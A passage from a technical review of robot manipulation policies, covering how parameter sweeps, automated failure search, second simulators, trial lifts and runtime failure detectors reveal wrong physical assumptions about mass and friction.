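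The table shows two policies on ten tasks after the camera angle changed. Apart from the success rates, the figures are typical changes from each policy's normal behaviour, measured only in successful attempts. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a higher value means less smooth movement.

| | π₀.₅ | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
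| Jerk of the hand | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper opening and closing | +37.8% | +2.5% |

The policies had nearly equal success rates, but π₀.₅ took noticeably longer and moved its gripper much more, possibly because it was repeating failed grasps. A policy that succeeds more often can even have its motion disturbed more. On longer tasks with a changed background, π₀.₅ succeeded in 96.9% of attempts and VLANeXt in 79.4%, but jerk typically increased by 8.2% for π₀.₅ and 2.7% for VLANeXt.

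None of the seven changes altered mass or friction, and all the tests took place in simulation. The study is therefore good evidence that success rate is a coarse measure, but only indirect evidence about physical assumptions. ManiPhysicsBench provides direct evidence, because almost every egg its policies delivered would have been cracked.

The success rate can also err in the other direction, as SimuGuard showed by finding failures that the physics engine had caused.

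### Failures on a cheap robot arm

Tests on real hardware give a closer view of what happens after something goes wrong. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on an inexpensive open-source arm with loose joints, delayed controls and imprecise motors. Three were VLAs (π₀.₅, SmolVLA and Wall-X), and the fourth was ACT, a smaller policy trained only by imitation. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each of four tasks, 320 attempts in all.

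The researchers first planned to order the tasks by how much understanding each required. They dropped this plan because, in early laboratory trials, policies could sometimes complete a task by relying on learned associations between images and movements, without the understanding the task was meant to test. Success on a task therefore could not be reliably attributed to understanding.

| Policy | Successes in 80 attempts | Failed attempts with "state mismatch" | Recoveries |
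|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 45 | 16 of 35 | 8 of 26 |
| Wall-X | 41 | 24 of 39 | 8 of 39 |
| ACT | 27 | 52 of 53 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 38 of 54 | 1 of 31 |

State mismatch means the policy carried on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box after a failed grasp. ACT and SmolVLA had almost the same number of successes, but state mismatch occurred in nearly all of ACT's failures and about 70% of SmolVLA's. Most failed attempts also included an unstable grasp and repeated movements that made no progress.

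Yu and Qiu write that they assigned one main cause to each failed attempt, but they list over 90% of each policy's failures under both unstable grasps and repetition. The counts therefore show that these problems are common, but not which one caused a given failure. The study also didn't vary mass or friction, and much of the trouble probably came from the hardware.

The loops resemble the behavior of the agent that kept repeating its wrong guess. If a grasp fails and the pen stays in the same place, a policy with no record of the attempt gets the same input as before, and nothing in that input would lead it to act differently. Yu and Qiu didn't test this explanation, and an imprecise arm could produce similar loops by missing the pen each time.

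### Acting before the evidence arrives

If a mug slips from a gripper 80 cm above the floor at the start of a 2.5-second action chunk, it lands after 0.4 seconds, and the arm keeps moving the empty gripper towards the shelf for another 2.1 seconds. The policy receives no new image until the chunk ends, so the first evidence that its friction assumption was wrong is an image of the mug on the floor.

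Many policies shorten this delay by executing only part of each chunk. If the robot carries out 10 of the 50 steps before the policy computes a new chunk, the longest wait falls to half a second, and the average wait for a slip at a random moment falls from 1.25 seconds to 0.25. That is soon enough to catch a mug sliding slowly through the fingers, but often too late to catch one that has already left them.

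The usual reply to worries about chunks is that closed-loop control, which corrects the robot's actions as new observations arrive, repairs most errors before they matter, and there is good evidence for this. π₀.₅ and Wall-X each moved a pen from left to right in 19 of 20 attempts on the SO-101 arm, despite its loose joints and delays. In simulation, Xue and colleagues' robot pushed objects almost as well with a rough estimate of mass and friction as with exact values.

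Across the four policies, Yu and Qiu counted 127 occasions on which a policy could have recovered from a failure. The policies recovered on 19 of them. They received new camera images after the error, so a lack of observations can't be the whole explanation. They had learned from demonstrations, and if the demonstrators rarely dropped anything, the recordings contained few examples of what to do after a drop.

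Successful corrections can also keep a wrong assumption hidden for longer. When π₀.₅ dropped the bowl and picked it up again, the second attempt succeeded, so the statistics did not count the drop as a failure. A policy that regularly grips too loosely could score well with wooden bowls, and its developers would learn about the loose grip when the policy first handled glass.

Evidence of an error sometimes appears before the outcome, however. Lin and colleagues' robot estimates an object's mass without added sensors by lifting it 15 cm and comparing its joint torques with those from an empty lift. The estimates tracked the true masses of objects from 13 to 963 g. *PhyPush* (2026) estimates physical properties from the speed of the robot's hand during a single push. An ordinary arm thus produces evidence about weight early in a lift, well before it reaches the shelf, but a policy in the middle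 of an action chunk doesn't use it.

A policy's movements over many attempts can also warn of failures. Higham and colleagues compared 63 combinations of policy, task group and change, and found that the conditions that reduced success most also tended to alter movement most in the attempts that succeeded. The rank correlation was 0.56 for gripper movement and 0.52 for duration, where 1 is a perfect match. Developers who see a policy opening and closing its gripper more often than usual therefore have some reason to expect failures, even if every attempt so far has succeeded. Both correlations are only moderate, and they don't identify the cause.

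Some errors give more warning during the motion than others. A heavy carton makes the arm sag while the carton is still close to the table, and a mug may creep through the fingers before it falls. An egg leaves almost no time to react. If the policy has already commanded the gripper to close fully, the force can exceed the 5 N that cracks the shell almost as soon as the fingers touch it.

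## Finding wrong assumptions before the robot acts

A robot can crack an egg before it has time to react, so developers have to find wrong assumptions in advance. They can test the policy across a range of masses and friction coefficients, search automatically for conditions that make it fail, or compare the outcomes in two simulators. The robot can also test the object first with a small, harmless movement. Probes of the policy's internal representations and beliefs inferred from its choices are less useful here, since neither shows directly which objects the robot will drop.

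### Changing one physical quantity at a time

A parameter sweep measures a validity range by changing one physical quantity and nothing else. For the friction of a mug, the tester would work through these steps:

1. Define success before the first attempt, including any limit on damage. A mug that arrives cracked should count as a failure.
2. Fix the scene, the instruction and a set of starting positions, say 20. If the policy generates its actions from random numbers, use the same random numbers at every friction value.
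3. Choose friction values that extend beyond those the robot is likely to meet.
4. Run the policy from every starting position at every value.
5. Record the gripper's commands and forces as well as the outcomes.
6. Find where the success rate crosses the chosen level, and test more values around that point.

The tester also has to check that the change takes effect. If the gripper pads have such a high friction coefficient that the simulator ignores the mug's own, the policy will seem to handle any mug. A scripted grip with a known outcome exposes this. Two fingers that each press a 300 g mug with 4 N should drop it once the coefficient falls below 0.37. If they still hold it at 0.2, the sweep isn't changing the friction between the pads and the mug.

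On a real robot, a tester can hide a weight in an opaque container or put slippery tape on the fingers. Doing both at once confounds the comparison, as with the light cube in the throwing experiment.

In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) in effect swept the centre of mass over two values. A real robot arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target position, with a 143 g metal weight fixed near the bottom or the top of the T. One of their policies had trained in simulation with domain randomisation, on centres of mass from 3.5 cm below the block's middle to 7.5 cm above it. It succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts with the weight at the bottom (centre of mass 0.7 cm below the middle) and in 5 of 21 with the weight at the top (6.1 cm above). Both real centres of mass were inside the training range. Moving the weight also changes how hard the block is to turn, so the two settings differ in slightly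 more than the centre of mass.

### Separating physics from wording and appearance

Changing an object's mass often means changing the instruction or the image too, as in Xu's experiment with milk cartons. A tester can separate the effect of mass from the effect of wording by running all four combinations of light or heavy carton and old or new instruction.

Suppose that with the original instruction, a policy succeeds 90% of the time with the light carton and 86% with the heavy one. With the new instruction, it succeeds 60% of the time with the light carton and 55% with the heavy one. The extra mass lowers the success rate by 4 or 5 percentage points, and the new wording lowers it by about 30. A tester who compared only the first and last conditions would blame the mass for the whole 35-point drop. Xu's design did not test the heavy carton with the original instruction, the condition that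 would have isolated the effect of mass most directly.

The same design works for appearance. One mug could contain a thin, very light disc painted to look like coffee, and another could look empty but have a weight under a false bottom. In a simulator, the tester can set the mass and appearance independently.

If the success rate doesn't change, recording the commands, as Xu did, shows whether the policy is responding to the mass or relying on excess force.

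### Why single sweeps miss combinations

The table below contains invented results for a policy that squeezes every mug with about 4 N per finger. Each entry is the number of successes in 20 attempts.

| Mass of the mug | Friction 0.3 | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 300 g | 1 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 400 g | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 500 g | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

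Suppose the tester requires 18 successes and treats a 300 g mug with a friction coefficient of 0.5 as normal. Sweeping friction at the normal mass produces only the 300 g row, which shows that the policy works at coefficients of 0.4 and above, with the limit between 0.3 and 0.4. Sweeping mass at the normal friction produces only the 0.5 column, which shows that the policy works up to 400 g.

A 400 g mug with a friction coefficient of 0.4 lies within both ranges, but the policy dropped it in 18 of 20 attempts. The grip depends on the ratio of mass to friction, and each sweep held one of the two at a value that made gripping easy.

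Testing the whole grid takes 16 settings instead of 7. That is practical for two quantities but not for many. With six quantities and ten values of each, single sweeps need 55 settings, while the full grid needs a million. A tester who knows the mechanics can avoid some of this work by sweeping the ratio of mass to friction directly, but not every interaction is known in advance.

Twenty attempts per setting also leave the limits uncertain, since even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 86% at the usual 5% level.

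Finally, a sweep tests only the quantities that someone thought to vary. A sweep of viscous friction would not have shown that the six-legged robot needed to be trained with static friction.

### Searching for failures automatically

If there are too many combinations of conditions to test, a program can choose which to try. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to find conditions under which the robot's policy fails.

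The method starts with a limited set of attempts under known changes, such as a different object colour or darker lighting, and labels each attempt as a success or a failure. A network converts the image and a short text description of each attempt into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training moves attempts with the same outcome closer together and attempts with different outcomes further apart. The searching policy then moves through the space and earns a reward when the nearest recorded attempt is a failure. The reward shrinks with distance from recorded attempts. A penalty for choosing the same point repeatedly keeps the search from returning to one known failure.

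The search takes each outcome from the nearest recorded attempt, so the search itself doesn't require running the robot. In simulated tests and on a real arm, it found up to 23% more distinct failures than methods that ask a vision-language model where the robot is likely to fail. A simpler version picks changes from a list and applies them one after another until the robot fails. For example, it might make the table black, then halve the light, then change the table size. It can find harmful combinations that testing each change alone would miss.

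Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict failures without ever running the robot in the changed scene. They take camera images from the start of normal attempts, and an image-editing model changes them according to a written request, for instance to add a person near the table. A vision-language model rejects edits that don't match the request. The method then measures how far each edited image lies from normal images in the policy's internal activations, and counts it as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is

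1 − (share of edited images that are anomalies).

The researchers choose the anomaly threshold so that the same formula predicts the policy's actual success rate under normal conditions. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of the normal images must exceed the threshold. If 90% of the edited images then exceed it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The researchers checked the predictions for two policies and twelve kinds of change against more than 500 attempts on real robots. The predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut a policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter more, which would have been hard to guess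 in advance. When the researchers collected new demonstrations under the three conditions predicted to be worst and retrained the policy, its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

An average error of 19 points is too large for deciding whether a policy is safe to use, but small enough for choosing which conditions to test first.

### Visible and invisible causes of failure

These searches have mostly looked for failures with causes visible to a camera. *RoboMD*, for example, describes changes in colour, lighting, shape and size. Predictive red teaming can't find a failure caused by hidden mass, because it would predict the same success rate for a full opaque carton as for an empty one.

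Sagar and colleagues point out that using anomalies to predict failures has a more general weakness, because a policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones. For example, a wet mug in an ordinary kitchen may resemble those in the policy's training data and still slip.

Their own search could have trouble with hidden mass too. If a full and an empty carton produce the same image and text, they occupy the same point in the space, even if one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Adding the mass to the text description would separate them. The version that picks changes from a list could also include mass and friction, if a simulator runs each combination and returns the outcome. In the mug example, such a search could reach 400 g and a friction coefficient of 0.4 without testing the entire grid.

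The failures a search finds aren't a random sample, so their number is a poor indicator of how often the robot will fail in use. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since it may not have tested the situations in which the robot fails.

### Running the plan in a second simulator

A search that relies on a faulty simulator will report faulty outcomes. Developers can check for this by running the same plan in another physics engine. If a plate hangs from one open finger in the first engine and falls in the second, at least one engine is wrong, and the developers know which plan to examine.

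The tester can replay the recorded commands or let the policy act again from the same starting position. A replay keeps the commands fixed, so any difference in the outcome comes from the simulators. A new run is closer to what will happen on a real robot because it shows whether the policy can correct for the difference. Within a single action chunk, the two methods are nearly equivalent.

The second predictor can also be a learned world model, which may predict future images, object positions or contacts. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator can be good enough to rank policies but still unsafe for training them, because training may exploit its errors. Developers should therefore keep the second predictor out of training, because once a policy has been trained in both simulators, agreement between them is no longer an independent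 check.

### From a plausible video to a robot action

A video world model can show a robot completing a task in a way no real robot could. WorldPhy tested for this by scoring the videos. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) instead turns each video into robot commands and executes them.

A video model receives a picture of the scene and an instruction, and generates a video of either a human hand or a robot arm doing the task. If the video shows a hand, software tracks the fingers and converts their motion into gripper movements. If it shows a robot arm, a network estimates the joint movements from successive frames. A simulated robot then performs these movements in a reconstruction of the scene. Each task has ten starting arrangements.

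The table shows three of the tasks. Wan 2.6 had the best overall results among the models tested. The last column shows Cosmos-Predict2.5, another video model, after further training on 50 real robot recordings per task.

| Task | Wan 2.6, human hand | Wan 2.6, robot arm | Retrained Cosmos, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Put an object on a plate | 70% | 20% | 40% |
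| Put an object in a drawer | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Across the tasks, Wan 2.6 succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts with human-hand videos and in 0% to 50% with robot videos. The models got nearly perfect scores for the same videos on a common test of visual plausibility. In one video, the fingers touch an object without gripping it, but the object still rises. When the simulated robot copied the movement, the object stayed where it was.

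Most of the failures probably come from the generated videos rather than from the conversion or the simulator. When the researchers put videos of successful real attempts through the same process, the simulated robot repeated the success for 97% of the videos of human hands and 96% of those of robot arms. They also replayed 140 real robot recordings, half of them failures, in the reconstructed scenes and got the same outcome every time.

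Some of those errors don't concern physics, however. The models often distorted the shape of the robot arm, which leads to wrong joint movements even if the object behaves correctly. A developer also needs a second predictor to predict the result of commands that a policy has already chosen. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it lets each model generate its own way of doing the task. It does show that a convincing video of success is poor evidence that a plan will work.

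### Predicting real motion with touch data

In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that takes the robot's commands as input. They first trained it in MuJoCo on simulated attempts by a robot hand, 8,000 for a single mustard bottle and 15,000 for a set of 40 objects. They then trained it further on fewer real attempts, recorded with touch sensors in the fingertips.

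The network receives the recent positions of the object and the hand, the commands, the object's shape, and a signal for whether any fingertip is touching the object. It first predicts when contact will occur, then uses that prediction to estimate the object's motion. Predicting contact separately helps because an object's motion can change abruptly when a finger touches it or loses hold, and a network that predicts only smooth motion tends to miss these changes.

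The researchers report a "task success rate" of 73.7% for the single object and 64.7% for several objects. This is the share of predictions that put the object within 5 cm of where it really ended up, not the share of tasks a robot completed. A network trained only on the real attempts scored 52.6% and 47.1%, so the simulated data helped. The first two percentages match 14 of 19 and 11 of 17 attempts, which suggests that the tests were small.

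Jing and colleagues propose using the predictor to estimate how well a policy will perform on a real robot, but they don't report the comparison needed to support that use, which is between predicted and real success rates for several policies. About a quarter of the single-object predictions were off by more than 5 cm, and even a prediction within 5 cm can be wrong about the outcome, for instance if a mug stops just short of the edge of a table instead of going over it. A tester should therefore treat a predicted failure as a reason to run a real trial rather than proof that the policy would fail.

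The touch signal also registers only contact, not the size of the force or the direction of slip, so it can't directly show whether a grip is secure or barely holding.

### Errors that both predictors share

Two predictors that agree can both be wrong. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly predicts success for 10% of plans. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of plans, so the second simulator will catch nine in ten of the first one's errors. But if every error comes from a table of friction coefficients that both simulators use, they will be wrong about the same 10% of plans, and the second simulator won't catch any of the first one's errors.

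Two physics engines often share errors because developers tend to reuse object models, masses and friction values when they move a scene from one to the other. Both engines may also treat a cardboard box as rigid, or model too little joint friction, as the two simulators for the six-legged robot probably did.

Learned predictors have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. A network trained on simulated attempts learns the simulator's errors. If the real data added later include no wet mugs, the network may still wrongly predict that a wet mug will stay in the gripper.

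A tester can make the second check more independent by remeasuring the masses and friction coefficients instead of copying them, and by using a physics engine with a different contact model. The errors the two checks still share will show up only on real objects.

### Testing an object before committing to a plan

A robot can learn about an object with a trial action that is safe whatever the object's properties. For example, it could grip one of the opaque milk cartons with 4 N and try to lift it slightly. An empty carton rises and a full one stays on the table, and the test damages neither.

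Bayes' rule gives the probability that the carton is full after the test. Suppose one carton in five is full. In 90% of tests, a full carton stays on the table. An empty one also stays there in 10% of tests, because the fingers have missed it. If the carton doesn't rise, then

P(full | stayed) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

A second test with the same result raises the probability to about 0.95, if the two tests fail independently. The calculation is simpler with odds, which start at 1 to 4 for "full". Each test in which the carton stays put multiplies these odds by nine (the Bayes factor), because that result is nine times as likely for a full carton as for an empty one.

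If the robot had initially given "full" a probability of zero, no number of tests would have raised that probability. A robot that takes its first guess from a picture therefore has to leave some probability for the alternatives.

The test also has to produce different results for the values that matter. A gentle lift distinguishes a full carton from an empty one, but it doesn't show how much harder the robot could pull before the carton slipped. The test also can't detect later changes, such as somebody filling the mug while the robot holds it.

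### Finding a hidden centre of mass

In the T-block experiments, Wang and colleagues combined two estimates of the height of the block's centre of mass, one from images and one from how the block moved when pushed. GPT-5, a vision-language model, produced the image-based estimate, along with its own uncertainty. Ten small networks produced the other from the block's recent motion. The uncertainty of this motion-based estimate increased with the disagreement among the networks and with the noise each network predicted in its own estimate.

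The method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

θ = (θᵥ/σᵥ² + θₚ/σₚ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₚ²)

where θᵥ and σᵥ are the estimate and uncertainty from the picture, and θₚ and σₚ are those from pushing. This is Bayes' rule for two independent estimates with bell-shaped errors. With the weight at the top, the picture gave 4.0 cm with an uncertainty of 1.4 cm. If pushing gave 6.5 cm with an uncertainty of 0.7 cm, the second estimate would count four times as much as the first, and the combined estimate would be 6.0 cm. The true value was 6.1 cm.

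Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies that differed in the information they received about the centre of mass. The table shows how often each policy succeeded.

| Information about the centre of mass | Weight at the bottom | Weight at the top |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 23 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Picture and pushing | 24 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
| Picture only | 22 of 24 | 1 of 21 |
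| Pushing only | 19 of 24 | 3 of 21 |
| None (domain randomisation) | 19 of 24 | 5 of 21 |

With the weight at the top, combining the two sources worked much better than using either alone. The gap between 12 and 19 successes suggests that a better estimate would have helped further.

Part of that gap may be due to timing, because the robot estimated the block's centre of mass during the task instead of testing the block beforehand. In one attempt the researchers plot, the combined estimate approached the true value only after about 40 seconds, which was also the average length of an attempt. They suspect that when the robot relied on pushing alone, its early, badly aimed pushes moved the block into positions the policy had not trained on. A few test pushes before the task might prevent this, but the researchers didn't try that.

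The advantage was smaller with a hammer. Both the combined method and domain randomisation succeeded in all 15 attempts, and the combined method took 78 seconds on average, compared with 91 for domain randomisation. The times varied so much between attempts that this difference could easily be due to chance. Both experiments estimated only the position of the centre of mass along one axis, and used motion capture to locate the object.

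### Allowing for things the robot hasn't seen

A household robot may not know which quantity to measure. For example, a drawer may resist because of friction, a spring or a catch, and the catch may be released by a different part. In *Open-World Law-to-Action*, a vision-language model lists the movable parts in a kitchen, the forces that might resist each part, and what might lock it. A simulated robot then pushes the parts and uses the measured forces and motions to update the probability of each explanation.

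The method keeps the starting probability of each proposed force between 0.05 and 0.95, however confident the vision-language model is, so the picture alone never decides whether a force is present. At worst, the odds against the truth are 19 to 1, so evidence with a Bayes factor above 19 is enough to correct one wrong claim. For a soft-closing door, the vision-language model gave the damper a probability of 0.45. The robot succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts when the researcher treated anything below 0.5 as absent, and in all 80 when the damper remained a possibility.

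Some explanations produce the same measurements unless the robot chooses its test well. Suppose a drawer has to be lifted before it slides out, and lifting it slowly takes 12 N. That force could be all friction, or it could be 10 N of weight and 2 N of friction. The robot can tell the difference by letting the drawer sink slowly. If it has to hold the drawer up with 8 N while it sinks, then

weight = (12 + 8)/2 = 10 N, and friction = (12 − 8)/2 = 2 N.

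A robot that had only lifted the drawer might attribute the full 12 N to friction. To lower the drawer, it would then push down with 12 N instead of holding the drawer up with 8 N, an error of 20 N, or twice the drawer's weight. Adding the short reversal raised success on parts with two motions from 272 to 290 of 320 tasks.

The robot also keeps a probability that a part is held by a lock that isn't on its list. In trial kitchens, the vision-language model missed the part that releases a lock in 26 of 65 cases, or 40%. Before touching a part, the robot assigns a probability of 0.45 that it is free, 0.04 that it is permanently jammed, and 0.51 that it is locked. The probability that it is held by a lock with an unseen release is therefore 0.51 × 0.40, or about 0.20. If one attempt to move the part fails, the part is almost certainly not free, and this probability rises to 0.204/0.55, or about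 0.37.

Further pushing can't show whether the part is jammed or has an unseen release, because the part won't move in either case, so the robot has to look again. It requests a new image when the expected gain in success exceeds the penalty for requesting one. Here that happens at a probability of about 0.205, which a single failed attempt is enough to reach.

In one set of scenes, 27 drawers had to be lifted before they could be pulled open, and the vision-language model described all of them as ordinary sliding drawers. After the robot tried to pull them open and failed, the model identified the lifting motion in every case from a closer image. Over the whole set, this second look raised the number of successful tasks from 284 to 329 out of 366.

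The method still depends heavily on the initial list. In new kitchens, the robot completed 80% of tasks with the vision-language model's list and 98% when it knew every part. Most of the difference came from parts missing from the list. The method also draws its explanations from a fixed library of forces, so it can allow for an unseen part but not for a kind of resistance that the library lacks.

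All these results come from simulation. Success fell from 354 to 247 of 366 tasks when a simulated arm applied the forces, instead of the program applying them directly to the parts. The arm's inertia and friction interfered with the measurements, and a real arm's would probably do the same.

### What the methods cost and which to use first

Sweeps in a simulator mostly take computing time. On a real robot, if each attempt takes a minute, the seven settings in one row and one column of the mug table take 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the full grid takes 5 hours and 20 minutes. Automated search needs more preparation, either labelled attempts or access to the policy's activations, but can then examine many conditions without the robot. Using a second simulator means somebody has to rebuild the scenes and, for an independent check, measure the objects again.

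Testing every object by touch takes time. A five-second test lift for each of 100 mugs adds about eight minutes to a robot's day. Testing can also make the robot fail more often. The robot in *Open-World Law-to-Action* succeeded in all 80 attempts with a flap held by gas struts when it used a wrong but adequate model that counted the struts' force as friction. When it tried to identify the forces correctly, it succeeded in 64 to 66, mostly because the measurements used up the time allowed.

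A tester would therefore start with sweeps in the existing simulator, because they show which quantities matter. If the policy works at every value of a quantity that the robot is likely to meet, nobody needs to measure that quantity on each object. An automated search can then look for harmful combinations of the quantities that do matter. Next, the tester would use the second simulator to check the plans that failed or barely succeeded, and any plan on which the simulators disagree would be among the first tested on the real robot. Those real trials should use objects near the limits that the sweeps found, since ordinary mugs would mostly confirm what the simulator already predicted.

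Touching objects is worth the time when they look alike but need different actions, as the cartons do. Fragile objects need a gentler test. A robot could start by gripping an egg with 0.5 N per finger and tighten its grip only if the egg slipped.

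## Noticing a wrong assumption during execution

Even a robot that tests objects beforehand will detect some wrong assumptions only during the task. Whether it detects them soon enough depends on how early the evidence arrives and whether the robot can still undo its actions.

### Measured and predicted forces

The most direct evidence is a residual, the difference between a measured quantity and its predicted value. For a force sensor in the robot's wrist, the residual during a lift is

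r = F − (mₕ + m̂)(g + a)

where F is the measured force, mₕ the mass of the hand beyond the sensor, m̂ the expected mass of the object and a the hand's upward acceleration. If the object's true mass is m and everything else is accurate, r equals (m − m̂)(g + a). The full milk carton in Xu's experiment was 277 g heavier than the original, so a slow lift would produce a residual of about 2.7 N as the carton left the table. A camera image of the closed carton would look the same as before.

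In practice, the residual is never exactly zero. If the hand has a mass of 1 kg and the estimate of its acceleration is off by 0.5 metres per second squared, that error alone produces a residual of about 0.5 N. A monitor that raises an alarm at 1 N would ignore such errors and still detect the full carton, but it would miss extra mass below about 100 g.

A robot without a wrist sensor can instead compare the hand's expected motion with its actual motion, as Zhang and colleagues' correction for heavy objects does. The signal is weaker on a stiff arm, because an extra 277 g hardly makes the hand sag.

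A residual also requires a prediction, m̂. Most VLAs output movements without an expected force, so m̂ has to come from another source, such as recordings of earlier lifts. A wrong assumption produces a residual only once it affects the measured quantity. If a mug is wet but the grip still holds it, the wrist carries the same weight as with a dry mug, so the residual stays at zero until the mug slips.

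### How people correct their grip

People also combine a prediction with a correction. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Roland Johansson and Göran Westling had people lift a small object between thumb and index finger while sensors in the object recorded the forces. People increased their grip force as the lifting force increased, and they gripped silk surfaces harder than sandpaper ones. They set both forces largely in advance, based on the object's appearance and their memory of earlier lifts, because touch signals arrive too late to control the start of the movement.

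In a 2009 review, Johansson and Flanagan describe lifting an object as a series of contact events, including the first touch and the moment the object leaves the table. Each event produces a burst of nerve signals from the fingertips, which the brain compares with the signals it expects. If the object is lighter than expected, it leaves the table early and the person reduces the lifting force, usually too late to keep it from rising too fast. If it is heavier, the lift-off signal doesn't arrive on time, and the person increases the force until the object lifts. These corrections begin roughly a tenth of a second after the mismatch.

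A robot could use the absence of an expected event in the same way. Suppose the arm's upward pull on a milk carton grows by 5 N per second. An empty 31.7 g carton leaves the table after 0.06 seconds, but a full one takes 0.61 seconds. A monitor set for the empty carton that raises an alarm when lift-off is more than 0.1 seconds late would raise it while the full carton is still on the table.

People also remember the surprise and adjust their next lift. A policy with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier attempts starts the next lift with the same wrong assumption.

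### Scores from the policy's network and actions

Most failure detectors for learned policies calculate a score from the policy's internal activations or actions rather than from measured forces, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often report the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 50%.

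*SAFE* (2025) detects failures from the activations in a VLA's last layer. When the researchers plotted these activations for ten LIBERO tasks, those from failed runs on different tasks clustered in the same region. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise this region. In simulation, its ROC-AUC averaged about 78% on tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 74% for the best alternative. They also tested it on a real arm, recording 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

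*SAFE* uses coarse training labels that mark every step of a failed run as a failure, including the good steps before anything went wrong. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a detector so that its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful one. A second training term pushes the scores after the sharpest increase above those before it. The resulting alarms fall close to the moment that human annotators marked as the start of the failure, although the detector never received those annotations.

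*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar an observation is. A network learns to copy the outputs of a second, fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and its error is larger on unfamiliar observations. The second signal is the policy's uncertainty about what to do. The policy generates many action chunks from the same observation, and FIPER measures how widely they scatter. Two tight clusters, such as paths to the left and right of an obstacle, count as less uncertain than a broad spread.

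FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over several recent steps, because a policy can often succeed in an unfamiliar scene. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it flagged 91% of the failed runs and raised no alarm in 65% of the successful ones, giving a balanced accuracy (the mean of the two rates) of 78%. On average, the alarm came at 30% of the maximum run length.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures without access to the policy's network by comparing successive action chunks where they overlap. If a policy plans 50 steps and the robot executes 10 of them before the next plan, 40 steps appear in both chunks. A large average squared difference between the two versions means the policy has changed its plan. The detector also uses the overall size of the commands, since unusually large corrections often precede a failure. Using the first quarter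 of each run, it reached an average ROC-AUC of 75.8%, compared with about 71% for a version of the *SAFE* detector.

ActProbe still outperformed the other detectors on real hardware, but its accuracy was poor. Huang and colleagues trained it only in simulation, then ran it on a humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. It judged 11 of 24 attempts correctly, compared with 5 for the *SAFE* detector and 1 for a third detector. At least one of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right 12 or more times.

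Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to the policy's weights. They run the original policy alongside four altered copies, execute only the original's actions, and use the variance among all five sets of actions as the score. In familiar situations, small changes to the weights should hardly affect the action, because training has already determined the right one. In 6,000 simulated runs, the ROC-AUC averaged 86.6% but ranged from 64% to 96% between groups of tasks, so the average is a poor guide to how well the detector would do on a new group.

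A low score from any of these detectors may mean only that the policy is consistently wrong. On the SO-101 arm, policies often carried on as if a failed grasp had worked. Such a policy could produce smooth, consistent action chunks all the way to the box with nothing in its gripper.

### Turning a score into an alarm

The threshold determines how often a detector interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Researchers commonly set it by conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each of n successful runs and sort these scores. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is score number

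k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a target of 10%, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. Five of those places lie above the 46th score, so the chance that the rule raises a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This bound is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the researchers might have collected. For any one set, the long-run false-alarm rate would typically lie between about 6% and 14%.

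A small calibration set limits which targets the rule can guarantee. Römer and colleagues collected ten runs for each real task. With ten runs, the threshold for a 10% target is the highest of the ten scores, and no finite threshold guarantees a 5% target, which requires at least 19 runs.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A detector that outputs random numbers satisfies it by flagging about 10% of successful runs, but misses about 90% of failed ones. Only tests that include failures can show whether a detector is useful.

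Even a useful detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot handles 100 mugs a day and would drop two. A detector that catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of successes raises, on average, 1.8 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones a day, so about one alarm in six is correct.

In Römer and colleagues' tests, FIPER got its best overall results with a threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover. With a covered threshold, it flagged 72% of failures instead of 91%, and the average alarm came at 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%. But false alarms also fell, from 35% of successful runs to 16%. That is still above the targets of 1 to 10%, probably because the tests included conditions that differed from those used for calibration.

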